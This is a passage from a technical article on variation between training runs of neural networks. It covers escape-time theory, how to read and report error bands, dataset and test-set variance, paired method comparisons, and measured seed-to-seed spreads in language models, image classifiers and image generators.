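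Wider networks make the escape time more predictable. Arnaboldi and colleagues extend their formula to a network of p hidden units with fixed output weights. The random part of the escape time depends mainly on the sum of the units' squared initial overlaps, which varies less in relative terms as p grows. With 50 units, the formula implies that escape times, measured in units of 1/λ, vary across random starts about a tenth as much as with one unit. Width reduces the average escape time less. Even at infinite width and with the best step size for each width, the number of examples needed to escape falls only by a factor of (12 + Δ)/(2 + Δ) at leading order, or 6 without label noise, and it still grows like d log d.

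### The information exponent

Whether a random start is near a flat point depends on the non-linear function f that the model applies to x·w. For a standard Gaussian z, the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are uncorrelated with each other. Any reasonable f is a constant plus a weighted sum of these polynomials, and the information exponent k is the lowest degree with a non-zero weight. Phase retrieval uses f(z) = z², which has exponent 2. The function z³ has exponent 1 because it is correlated with z, while z³ − 3z has exponent 3.

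If w and w\* have length 1, the average of f(x·w)f(x·w\*) is a power series in the overlap m whose first non-constant term is proportional to mᵏ. Near m = 0, gradient descent therefore changes the overlap at an average rate proportional to mᵏ⁻¹.

With k = 1, the push does not vanish at m = 0, so the overlap grows at once and its random initial value, of order 1/√d, hardly matters. SGD needs a number of examples proportional to d, and runs agree as usual. With k = 2, the push is proportional to m, so SGD needs on the order of d log d examples and escape times have a constant spread, as in phase retrieval.

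With k = 3 or more, the push from an overlap of order 1/√d is far weaker, and the required number of examples grows like a higher power of d. Under gradient flow with k = 3, the overlap obeys m′ = cm² for some constant c, and from a positive start g/√d it takes a time of about √d/(cg) to escape. The random start therefore multiplies the escape time instead of adding to it. Among runs with positive g, the upper quartile of the escape times is 3.6 times the lower one at every d, so even the relative spread does not shrink as d grows.

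SGD with steps of order 1/d does not follow this path, as Rangriz shows for weights whose length can change. Near m = 0, the random part of the steps keeps lengthening the weights, and their length settles only if the average step shortens them by the same amount. This shortening also reduces their overlap with w\*. With k = 3 or more, no other effect is proportional to the overlap, so the magnified overlap always returns towards zero. It fluctuates at order 1, and the actual overlap stays near 1/√d throughout the scaled times the theorem covers.

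At k = 2 there is also an outward push, and either effect can be stronger. For phase retrieval, the overlap grows when the part of w perpendicular to w\* settles at a length below 1, and shrinks when it settles above 1. Rangriz finds that if the label noise has a variance of at most 4, the overlap grows at every step size for which the length settles. With more noise, the overlap shrinks in a narrow range of step sizes. At a variance of 10, this range is 0.0455 to 0.0475 in Rangriz's step-size constant, which is half of γ because Rangriz's loss lacks the factor ½. Above that range, the length grows without limit.

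Before any run escapes the flat point, all runs have nearly the same risk, so a band around them is very narrow. This band does not show how far apart the escapes will be, or whether a given run will escape during the experiment.

### Runs that end at different solutions

A random start can determine which solution a run reaches, whereas random escape times only delay some runs. Ben Arous and colleagues train a network with two hidden ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, to separate two Gaussian clusters. The network outputs the probability of the positive class. When the clusters are very tight, half of the random starts lead to a classifier with a large error.

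The signs of the two output weights may explain this. If both are positive, the network can never give the positive class a probability below ½, and if both are negative, it can never give one above ½. Two random weights have the same sign half the time. Increasing the input dimension does not average out this randomness, because there are still only two output weights.

A harder task has four clusters in an XOR arrangement, with opposite clusters in the same class. With four hidden units, the probability of a poor classifier is 29/32. The remaining 3/32 is the product of two probabilities. There is a 3/8 chance that two output weights are positive and two negative, and then a ¼ chance that each pair of units with the same sign divides its two clusters between them.

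In these examples, each run still follows deterministic equations closely after its start, but different starts lead to different curves. The average loss lies between the levels that the runs reach, and shifting the runs in time does not make them agree. In the two-cluster problem, the poor solutions are unstable, so a run could eventually leave them, but the noise vanishes in some directions, so the run may stay near them for a very long time. The probability of reaching the best possible classifier tends to 1 as the number of hidden units grows. Trained transformers can also produce results with two separate peaks, which the section on measured variation describes.

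## How to read a band drawn over several runs

Plots of training curves often shade a region around the average of a few runs. The region may be a run band, which lies between two percentiles of the individual results, such as the 10th and the 90th. It may be a confidence interval for the mean, which is a range for the average over all possible runs. Or it may be a prediction interval, which is a range for the result of the next run. Papers are sometimes unclear about what their error bars show, according to the University of Edinburgh course notes *error bars*, and the choice among these regions can change the width by a factor of three or more.

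### Three intervals from the same runs

Suppose that m runs have mean x̄ and standard deviation s at some time, and that the results are normally distributed. NIST's *PREDICTION LIMITS*, a page of documentation for statistical software, gives an interval for the average of k new runs:

x̄ ± t s √(1/m + 1/k)

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and is 1.383 for an 80% interval from ten runs. Setting k = 1 gives the prediction interval. As k grows without limit, the average of the new runs approaches the true mean, and the formula gives the confidence interval. The prediction interval is therefore √(m + 1) times as wide as the confidence interval, or √11 ≈ 3.3 times for ten runs.

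| Runs m | Half-width of 80% confidence interval | Half-width of 80% prediction interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 s | 2.18 s | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.69 s | 1.68 s | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.44 s | 1.45 s | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.24 s | 1.33 s | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.13 s | 1.30 s | 10.0 |

With more runs, the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero. The prediction interval and the run band settle at 1.28 true standard deviations on either side of the mean, because more runs don't make a single run less variable. An 80% confidence interval from ten runs contains about 31% of future runs, and one from a hundred runs contains about 10%.

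For a well-behaved statistic, all three intervals narrow as the dimension d grows, because s shrinks like 1/√d. Paquette and colleagues used ten runs at every size, so the narrowing in their 2022 plot means the same thing whichever interval they drew. But the meaning of the width at a given size depends on the interval. At d = 400, a confidence interval from ten runs is about as narrow as a run band at d = 3,400.

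Patterson, Neumann and colleagues show the contrast on real training runs in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simple control task, and drew both a confidence interval for the mean and a tolerance interval. A tolerance interval is a run band widened until it contains a stated share of all possible runs with a stated confidence. The tolerance interval is much wider than the confidence interval around the same mean.

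Even a correctly named interval can have the wrong width. In *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe their shaded regions as 95% confidence intervals over ten runs, but they multiply the standard error by 1.96, which assumes that the standard deviation is known. When it is estimated from ten runs, the multiplier should be 2.262. With 1.96, the interval contains the true mean about 92% of the time.

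Sun and colleagues also compared their intervals with bootstrap intervals, which are found by repeatedly drawing ten results with replacement from the ten observed and taking percentiles of the resulting means. The two sets of intervals agreed closely, but this does not confirm the coverage. A bootstrap of m runs understates the variance of their mean by a factor of (m − 1)/m, so its intervals are also too narrow.

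*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls its shaded regions "95% bootstrap confidence intervals", but its formula is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with no resampling, so it is less clear what the bands show. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) state clearly what their band shows in a caption in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*: "Mean with 95% bootstrap CI over 50 seeds".

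### How little ten runs say about a width

Ten runs estimate the mean fairly well but the spread only roughly. For any continuous distribution of results, an eleventh run is equally likely to take each of the eleven ranks. It therefore falls between the lowest and highest of the first ten with probability 9/11, or 82%, and between the second-lowest and second-highest with probability 7/11, or 64%.

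A band labelled "10th to 90th percentile" is close to the second case. With ten runs, numerical software commonly places the 10th percentile nine tenths of the way from the lowest value to the second-lowest, so the band contains about two thirds of future runs on average, not 80%.

These figures are averages over many sets of ten runs, and the range from a particular set can cover less. With 95% confidence, the range from the lowest to the highest of ten runs contains at least 61% of all possible runs. Without assuming a distribution, it takes 22 runs to raise that to 80% at the same confidence, and 46 runs to raise it to 90%.

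Even if the errors are normal, ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation. Its 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate, s. If s is 7% of the excess loss, the interval is about 5% to 13% of the excess loss.

Comparing the bands at two sizes is harder than reading one band, because both widths are uncertain. Under the 1/√d law, a fourfold increase in d halves the standard deviation. With ten runs at each size, an estimated ratio of 2 between the standard deviations has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 4.0, and a standard test for unequal variances at the 5% level would detect the halving only about half the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 24 runs at each size.

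Spreading the sizes further apart is cheaper than adding runs. Between d = 50 and d = 3200, the predicted ratio is 8, which ten runs at each end easily distinguish from 1. If the spread shrinks like d^(−a), those twenty runs determine the exponent a to within about ±0.17. That is just enough to put the slower d^(−1/3) decline found earlier for heavy-tailed noise at the edge of the interval around ½. (The calculation assumes normal errors, which heavy tails violate, so a real test would need more runs.)

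### What the seed redraws

A band shows only the variation from sources of randomness that changed between the runs. These can include the initial weights, the training data, the order of the examples and the test set. In one-pass training, a new stream of examples changes both the data and their order.

Runs may still vary when every seed is fixed. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, states that fixed seeds give exactly the same outcome if everything else stays the same. In practice, other things often change. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, even code with no random numbers often gives different results when run on the same data. One cause is that parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly. Training can amplify the difference.

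The law of total variance shows how a tight band can miss a large spread. If L is the final loss and D the dataset, then

Var(L) = E[Var(L | D)] + Var(E[L | D])

The first term is the variance between seeds on one dataset, averaged over datasets. The second is the variance between datasets once each dataset's result is averaged over seeds. Ten seeds on one dataset give information about only the first term.

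Least squares provides an extreme case. Suppose a model with 200 weights trains on 1,000 examples with Gaussian target noise until it reaches the least-squares solution. Every run on that dataset ends with the same training loss, so the band over seeds has zero width. Across datasets, the minimum training loss is σ²/2n times a chi-squared variable with n − d degrees of freedom, and its relative standard deviation is

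√(2/(n − d)) = √(2/800) = 5%

If the choice of dataset causes a spread of 5%, and training stops while the order of the examples still causes a spread of 1%, the total spread is √(5² + 1²) = 5.1%. Ten runs on one dataset would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.7%. That interval is for the average on that dataset, and it greatly understates the uncertainty about a new one.

Running more seeds on the same dataset does not solve this. With J datasets and m runs on each, the variance of the overall average is V_D/J + V_S/(Jm), where V_D and V_S are the variances due to datasets and seeds. In the example, ten runs on one dataset give a standard error of 5.0%, and one run on each of ten datasets gives 1.6%. Two runs on each of five datasets give 2.3%, but also allow rough separate estimates of V_D and V_S.

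Real experiments can estimate the variance from several sources, one at a time. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) redrew each source 200 times while holding the others fixed, and found that resampling the data contributed the most variance. This design leaves out interactions, so the separate variances need not add up to the total. For example, the same data order may affect two initializations differently.

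A band drawn over several runs can also miss variation from the choice of test set. All runs usually share one test set, so if it happens to contain easy examples, every result improves together. At an error rate of 10%, a test set of 10,000 independent examples has a sampling error of 0.3 percentage points, which could be much larger than the differences between runs.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) works out how a shared test set affects a comparison of methods. A shift that affects all runs equally cancels from the difference between two methods. If one method does unusually well on those particular examples, that advantage does not cancel, shrink with more runs or show up in the variance between runs, so the result is valid only for that test set. Resampling the test examples can estimate this error for new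 examples from the same population, but not for a different benchmark.

Resampling only the test examples leads to the opposite mistake, because it ignores the effect of retraining. In simulations where retraining varied a lot, Knopov and Shvai found that nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs averaged.

*Mind the Band* (Jin, Kim and Ye, 2026) compares image-generating models by a quality score in decibels, and reports both a bootstrap interval and the variation between repeated runs. The 95% bootstrap interval for differences between models is ±0.03 dB, while repeated runs differ by up to 0.12 dB in stable settings and up to 1.85 dB in an unstable one. A gap of 0.08 dB between two models would therefore lie well outside the bootstrap interval around zero but within the variation between repeated runs.

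### A band at each time and a band for the whole curve

Most software computes a band separately at each time. An 80% run band then contains 80% of runs at any one time, but fewer runs stay inside it for the whole of training. The same distinction applies to confidence intervals. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* contrasts pointwise coverage, which holds at each point separately, with uniform coverage, which holds for the whole curve.

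The number of runs that leave the band depends on how long their deviations last. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, once the loss has settled at its floor, a run's deviations at two points a scaled time τ apart have correlation e^(−γ(2−γ)τ). At γ = 1, a run that is well above the average will probably still be above it half a unit later. If we treat the deviation as the Gaussian process derived earlier, about a quarter of runs stay inside the 80% band for one unit of scaled time, and fewer than 1% stay inside for five. A band that contained 80% of runs for all five units would have to extend about 2.8 standard deviations either side of the mean, instead of 1.28.

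In a long experiment, nearly every run will briefly leave a pointwise band, so a brief exit does not indicate a problem. A whole-curve band is wider than necessary at any single time. In simulations for *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026), 95% whole-curve bands for survival curves covered the true value at individual times in 98–100% of cases.

Simulations with a known true curve can test how often a band contains the whole curve. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) constructs confidence bands for the entire median tuning curve and tests them this way. Tuning curves show how the best result improves as researchers try more settings. Over 1,024 repetitions, the share of bands that contained the whole true curve matched the stated level.

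Ten runs are enough to draw a band for the whole curve of the next run if the band's centre and shape come from elsewhere, such as the limit Ψ and the predicted variance V, or a separate set of runs. Each of the ten runs has a largest deviation from the centre over time, measured in predicted standard deviations. The next run's largest deviation is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven values. A band drawn at the second-largest of the first ten values therefore contains the whole next curve with probability 9/11.

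Correlation over time also makes a thousand recorded losses from one run less informative than a thousand independent observations. At the floor with γ = 1, averaging a run over ten units of scaled time, or 4,000 steps at d = 400, reduces the variance only as much as averaging 5.6 independent values would. Sun and colleagues handle this well when comparing final results by averaging the last 50 iterations of each run and counting that average as one observation.

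Smoothing curves before computing a band makes the band narrower. In the same example, a moving average over ten units reduces the standard deviation between runs to 42% of its original value. The narrower band is correct for the smoothed loss, but not for the loss at a single step.

### Logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal heights represent equal ratios, so the band's height shows the relative spread across runs. With noise-free targets, the relative spread grows as the loss falls, so the band widens over time on a logarithmic axis and nearly disappears on a linear one.

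A logarithmic axis can also make a substantial spread look negligible. If the axis covers four powers of ten in 10 cm, a band of ±10% is only about 2 mm thick. Plotting each run divided by the median run shows the spread much more clearly.

Symmetric intervals cause a different problem. The lower end of the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations is negative whenever the relative spread exceeds 78%, and a logarithmic axis cannot show it. The checklist for authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, warns against error bars that reach impossible values, such as negative error rates. (*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) includes the checklist's full wording.)

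Percentile bands avoid this because the 10th percentile of the log loss is the logarithm of the 10th percentile of the loss. One can also compute a confidence interval for the mean log loss and convert it back, but the result is an interval for the geometric mean of the loss. The geometric mean can differ greatly from the arithmetic mean when a few runs are extreme, as in the earlier example of a single Gaussian weight.

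### Comparing two methods

Two methods can have overlapping bands even if one does better with every seed. When both methods use the same random draws, they share part of the variation, and that part cancels from the difference. If each method's results have standard deviation σ and the correlation between paired results is ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends computing the difference for each seed and then an interval for the average difference.

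Suppose ten paired runs give an average difference of 1%, each method has a standard deviation of 5% across seeds, and the correlation ρ between paired results is 0.98. The differences then have a standard deviation of 1%, and the paired 95% interval is 0.3% to 1.7%. Treating the runs as two independent groups gives an interval of −3.7% to 5.7%.

Matching seeds does not guarantee such a high correlation. Two programs can start from the same seed and still use different random numbers, for instance if one draws an extra number early on. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), which compares training sets for a small object detector with four matched seeds, notes that matching the seeds does not make the runs identical, because the images and the resulting training paths differ. The measured correlation between paired runs shows whether matching helped.

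Very small numbers of pairs limit what any test can show. If one method wins with all k seeds, the two-sided sign test has a p-value of 2/2ᵏ. That is 0.25 for three seeds, about the number that *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) takes as typical, and 0.125 for four, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% level with either. The waste-detection paper acknowledges this limit and calls its bootstrap intervals descriptive. It reports all four results and lists the uncertainties that the intervals omit, including the choice of only 31 test photographs.

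*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses eight seeds and a test that flips the signs of the eight paired differences in all 256 possible ways. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.0078. The paper corrects for its six main comparisons with Holm's method, which at the 5% level requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Eight is the fewest seeds that can meet this threshold.

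A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that two methods are equally good. Wide intervals may only mean that there were too few runs. Knopov and Shvai instead choose the largest difference δ that would not matter in practice, and accept equivalence only if a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. If the methods are truly equal, an 80% chance of success requires about

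17 τ²/δ²

runs per method, where τ is the standard deviation between runs. They recommend at least five runs whatever the formula gives.

The paper's example is an earlier study that trained each of two methods only twice. The methods differed by less than 0.006 in AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, but the test did not confirm equivalence within 0.01. With τ estimated at 0.008, the formula gives 11 runs per method, or 12 after a correction for small samples. With two runs, the chance of confirming equivalence was about 3% even if the methods were identical.

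The estimate of τ came from only four runs, so the approximate 95% interval for the required number of runs per method is wide, from 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai's simulations suggest planning with an upper confidence limit for the variance rather than the estimate itself, which makes the main experiment less likely to be too small.

### Runs that fall into two groups

An average and a standard deviation describe a single cluster of results well, but they can mislead when there are two. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on one task. The average score was about −425, but the most likely score was about −450, and some runs reached −250. If every run had scored either −450 or −250, about one in eight would have scored −250, and none would have scored the average itself.

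A small second group of runs is easy to miss. In another task, about 5% of DQN runs failed badly. The probability that ten runs include no such failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and without one the results look better and more consistent than they should. In Patterson and colleagues' example, four kinds of confidence interval computed from ten runs excluded the true mean. It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

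In these cases, a success rate is more informative than a band. The rate is also uncertain, so it should be reported with a binomial interval. If all ten runs succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 69% to 100%, and if five succeed, it is 19% to 81%. Researchers should fix the threshold for success before looking at the results, because choosing it afterward could let them create or remove a group. A separate band for each group then shows how much runs with the same outcome differ.

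Some reports use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This makes it less sensitive to extreme results but, as Patterson and colleagues point out, can also hide the failures that a user would want to know about.

Random escape times, as in phase retrieval, need different treatment because all the runs eventually succeed. Listing the escape times and shifting the curves so that the escapes line up separates the delays from any other differences between runs.

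### What a narrow band supports

If a run band is narrow and drawn from enough runs, one more run with the same setup and the same sources of randomness would probably give a similar value of the plotted statistic. A single run at that problem size is then a good estimate of the typical result.

Agreement between runs does not show that a theory of the curve is correct. In the earlier example with training examples of unequal length, large runs agreed with each other but not with the Volterra equation. Checking that a theoretical curve lies inside a run band is also only a weak test. With ten runs, the edge of an 80% run band is about four standard errors from the mean, so a curve near the edge fits the average very badly. The confidence interval for the mean gives a stricter test, although with very many runs this test would also detect the small 1/d difference between the average and the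 limit.

A narrow band also doesn't show that the runs learned the same weights or make the same predictions. In the worked example with uncorrelated inputs and γ = 1, two independent runs at the floor have nearly equal losses, but their predictions for a new input differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.14, which is larger than the noise in the targets.

Other statistics, such as the error on a single example, need their own bands, and so do later stages of training. A narrow band at one size is evidence about another size only if a theorem or further experiments connect the two.

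### Reading and reporting a band

The NeurIPS checklist asks authors to state which sources of variability their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Recht (2025) criticizes this kind of requirement in *standard error of what now*, which traces how the instructions have grown and attributes the 2024 expansion to "some unknown person's lobbying". Error bars add little if they show a quantity that nobody wants to know, so the choice of interval should come first. The steps below work for both readers and authors.

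1. Identify the statistic, the problem size and the number of runs. Check whether the curve shows the total or the excess loss, and whether anyone smoothed it.
2. List what changed between runs and what stayed fixed: initial weights, data order, dataset, test set and hardware.
3. Match the interval to the question. Use a run band or prediction interval for the next run, a confidence interval for the average, and paired differences for a comparison. To convert a standard error into a standard deviation, multiply it by √m.
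4. State the level, the formula and whether the coverage applies at each time or to the whole curve. With few runs, use the t distribution if the errors look roughly normal.
5. Plot the individual runs when there are about ten or fewer, and report a success rate if they form groups.
6. To test how the spread changes with d, use widely separated sizes, the same number of runs at each, and an interval for the estimated exponent.

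## Measured variation between runs of neural networks

No theorem described so far covers a modern neural network trained with its usual optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so the linear theory can explain measurements on such networks only by analogy. It suggests that runs should agree on a statistic when the statistic combines many small random contributions and varies smoothly with the weights, and when training does not begin near an unstable point where chance determines the outcome. Language-model losses fit this description fairly well, but some narrower tests of ability do not.

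### The loss of language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually occur. This average covers many tokens and changes smoothly with the weights, and each training batch normally changes it only slightly.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a model with 300 million weights had losses with a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats when both the initial weights and the data order changed. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If the two effects were independent, changing both would give a standard deviation of 0.0105, but five runs are too few to rule out independence.

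Changing only the initial weights produces nearly the full spread between runs, so the runs do not seem to converge toward each other. In one-pass least squares, by contrast, runs on the same stream of examples end up with the same weights.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for a model with 35 million weights, the mean loss fell from 6.27 nats after one pass over the data to 2.93 after 48, and the standard deviation across four seeds fell from 0.026 to 0.002. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) and *LayerRoPE* (2026) also report small spreads. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) instead trained a larger model on three separately sampled sets of a billion tokens.

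| Source | Weights | Runs per setting | What changed | Standard deviation of loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Selecting Repetition Counts* | 35 and 50 million | 3–4 | Seed | 0.002–0.036 |
| *OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million | 5 | Initial weights and data order | 0.0027 |
| *LayerRoPE* | 58 and 134 million | 3 | Initial weights and data order | At most 0.016 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 5 | Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
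| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 3 | Training data | 0.0002–0.0032 |

These figures do not show whether the spread falls with size, because the data, training length and learning rate differ between rows. Networks with 35 and 50 million weights give a cleaner comparison, and both have a standard deviation of 0.002 at 48 passes. But under a 1/√d law, the standard deviation would fall by only 16% between these sizes, far too little to detect with three or four seeds.

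*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) finds that the variance in a network's outputs due to its initial weights is inversely proportional to its width, so the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√width. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) calculates fluctuations of the same order for wide networks. If the loss followed this rule, halving its standard deviation would take four times the width. That is about 16 times as many weights, because the number of weights in a hidden layer grows with the square of the width. The linear model needs only four times as many. An ensemble of narrow networks also performs worse than a single wide network, so narrow networks have a bias that averaging does not remove.

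### Spikes and divergence

For *PolyPythias* (2025), the largest multi-seed collection here, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained ten models at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, changing both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Training was largely consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in the loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. No smaller model did, so stability did not improve steadily with size. With ten runs, the 95% interval for the true rate of such outliers at 410 million weights is 3% to 56%.

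High learning rates can cause similar failures. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), five runs of a model with 111 million weights had very similar losses at most settings, but at the highest learning rate without decay, the loss sometimes spiked and did not fully recover.

Noisy data can also split the runs into two groups. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) used 20 seeds per setting and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run diverged on clean data. With noise mixed in, some seeds diverged and others with the same setup did not, and larger models were more sensitive.

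These failures resemble linear training near its stability limit, where a few runs can dominate the average. In both cases, random effects no longer stay small and cancel out.

### Similar losses, different answers

Models with similar losses can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models trained from different seeds agreed on multiple-choice answers, using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ settled at about 0.5.

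Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to each token. During training, these probabilities first become more alike, then diverge, and later slowly converge again. Larger models reach this second convergence faster, and the smallest never reach it. The models also agree more on frequent words than on rare ones. The average loss can hide these differences, since a higher probability for one token can offset a lower one for another.

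*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found the same contrast in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Across eight seeds, benchmark accuracy varied widely, but perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable. Much of the variation in accuracy remained when the runs differed only in their initial weights.

### Scaling collapse

Loss curves from models of different sizes can also agree after rescaling. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on generated images and chess games. They trained each size for the number of tokens that makes best use of its computing budget, then normalized each curve as

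ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

Here x is the fraction of training completed, L is the test loss, and L₀ is an estimate of the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. The normalized curves are almost identical across sizes.

A common formula for the loss explains why. Suppose that a model with p weights, after t tokens, has an average loss of

L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

apart from constant factors. Computing cost is proportional to tp. Minimising the loss at a fixed cost gives μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so the two terms keep the same ratio at every size. With r = ν/μ, the normalized curve becomes (r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1), which does not depend on p.

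These curves vary with the random seed. Qiu and colleagues compare Δ, the relative spread of the normalized curves, with σ, the relative spread of L − L₀ between seeds at one size. With a constant learning rate, Δ and σ are similar for most of training. When the learning rate decays to zero, Δ falls below σ for as much as the last half of training. They call this effect supercollapse.

Δ includes variation between seeds as well as between sizes, but normalization can cancel some of the seed variation because it divides each curve by that run's own final value. If ψ(t) is a run's relative deviation from the average at time t, normalization leaves approximately ψ(t) − ψ(end). A run that is 1% above average both at time t and at the end therefore has no deviation left at t. Decaying the learning rate reduces the remaining deviation because training then adds less new noise near the end.

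In the linear model, the effect of normalization on the spread between runs depends on how long deviations persist. Without target noise, relative deviations accumulate and do not fade, so the variance of ψ(t) is proportional to t, and the variance of ψ(t) − ψ(end) is proportional to the time remaining. The normalized spread is therefore smaller than the unnormalized spread throughout the second half of training, even with a constant step size. At the noise floor, deviations fade, and with γ = 1 the normalized spread is smaller only during the last 0.69 units of scaled time.

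Qiu and colleagues use a quadratic model whose equation for the average loss reduces to the Volterra equation in the case of linear regression. To predict the effect of changing the learning rate, they multiply the change by the measured gradient variance and a constant. The quadratic model suggests ¼ for this constant, and a fitted value of 0.21 works well across model sizes, schedules and training lengths. This is good evidence that the linear analysis describes how noise affects the average curve in these transformers, but weaker evidence about the spread between runs. Supercollapse itself does not show that σ falls with model size.

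*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives another example of shared noise. Three runs of a model with 124 million weights had matching effective learning rates, the same initial weights and the same data order. Their loss curves differed by 0.0018 to 0.0026 nats. Changing either the initial weights or the data order produced differences more than four times as large.

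### Image classifiers and luck on the test set

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) is an early large survey of how accuracy, rather than loss, varies with the seed. Picard trained three kinds of image classifier on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. For each kind, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and the best and worst seeds differed by about 0.5 points. All runs of each kind started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed changed only the initial weights of the new final layer and the composition of the batches. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the accuracy of 10,000 short runs from scratch had a standard deviation of 0.23 points and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%.

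Picard warned that researchers could mistake a lucky seed for a better method. The extremes do not show that any seed is special, because the observed ranges are close to those expected from a normal distribution. The expected range is 4.5 standard deviations in 50 draws and 7.7 in 10,000, or about 0.45 and 1.77 points here.

A model that scores above average on a test set is better only if it is also more accurate than average on new images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths and split the test images into two halves. After 64 epochs, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other, so most of their advantage was luck on particular images.

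Jordan then estimated the real differences. Let eᵢ be the fraction of runs that misclassify test image i. If errors on different images were independent across runs, the variance of the test error on n images would be

(1/n²) Σᵢ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

For the 64-epoch runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value is 0.149. Real differences between models make errors on different images rise and fall together, so the excess variance gives an estimate of the size of those differences. Their estimated standard deviation is only 0.033 points for these runs and 0.034 for 1,000 ImageNet networks trained from scratch. If Picard's ImageNet models behaved similarly, real differences would account for only about an eighth of the variance between those models.

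The classification of a single image is not a smooth statistic, because a tiny change in the weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Test accuracy is still stable because it averages many nearly independent errors. Making the test set four times as large would halve this part of the spread. A larger network would affect it only by changing which images the runs get wrong and how often.

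Jordan links this variation to calibration across runs, which means that among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats. For a two-class problem with this property and little real difference between models, the variance of the test error is about err/(2n), where err is the average error rate and n is the number of test examples. Calibration also implies that two runs disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong, so two runs with the average accuracy of 94.4% would disagree on about 5.6% of images.

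The real differences are not always small:

- After only four epochs on CIFAR-10, the estimated standard deviation is 0.52 points, most of the measured 0.56.
- Fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large on a small dataset gives an estimate of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base.
- ImageNet classifiers tested on sketches have an estimate of 0.257 points, more than seven times the value for ordinary test images.

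The first case may reflect incomplete training, though the number of epochs alone does not determine the variance. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) used a faster-converging method for at most 20 epochs, with 10,000 runs per setting. In every setting, the variance from real differences was at most a fifth of the test-set variance. More weights do not guarantee a smaller spread. BERT-Large is a counterexample, probably because its fine-tuning is unstable. Jordan has no explanation for the result on sketches.

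### Generated images

Researchers often evaluate generative models with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. A fixed image-recognition network computes features of real and generated images, and FID measures the distance between the means and covariances of the two sets of features. Because FID is a smooth function of these averages, it might vary less between runs as models grow.

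Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained four sizes of an image generator with about 25 seeds each. They generated ten sets of images from each trained model to separate differences between models from chance in the generated images. For one size after 400,000 steps, the average FID was 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between models and 0.14 between image sets from one model. Generating more images from one model therefore leaves most of the uncertainty unchanged.

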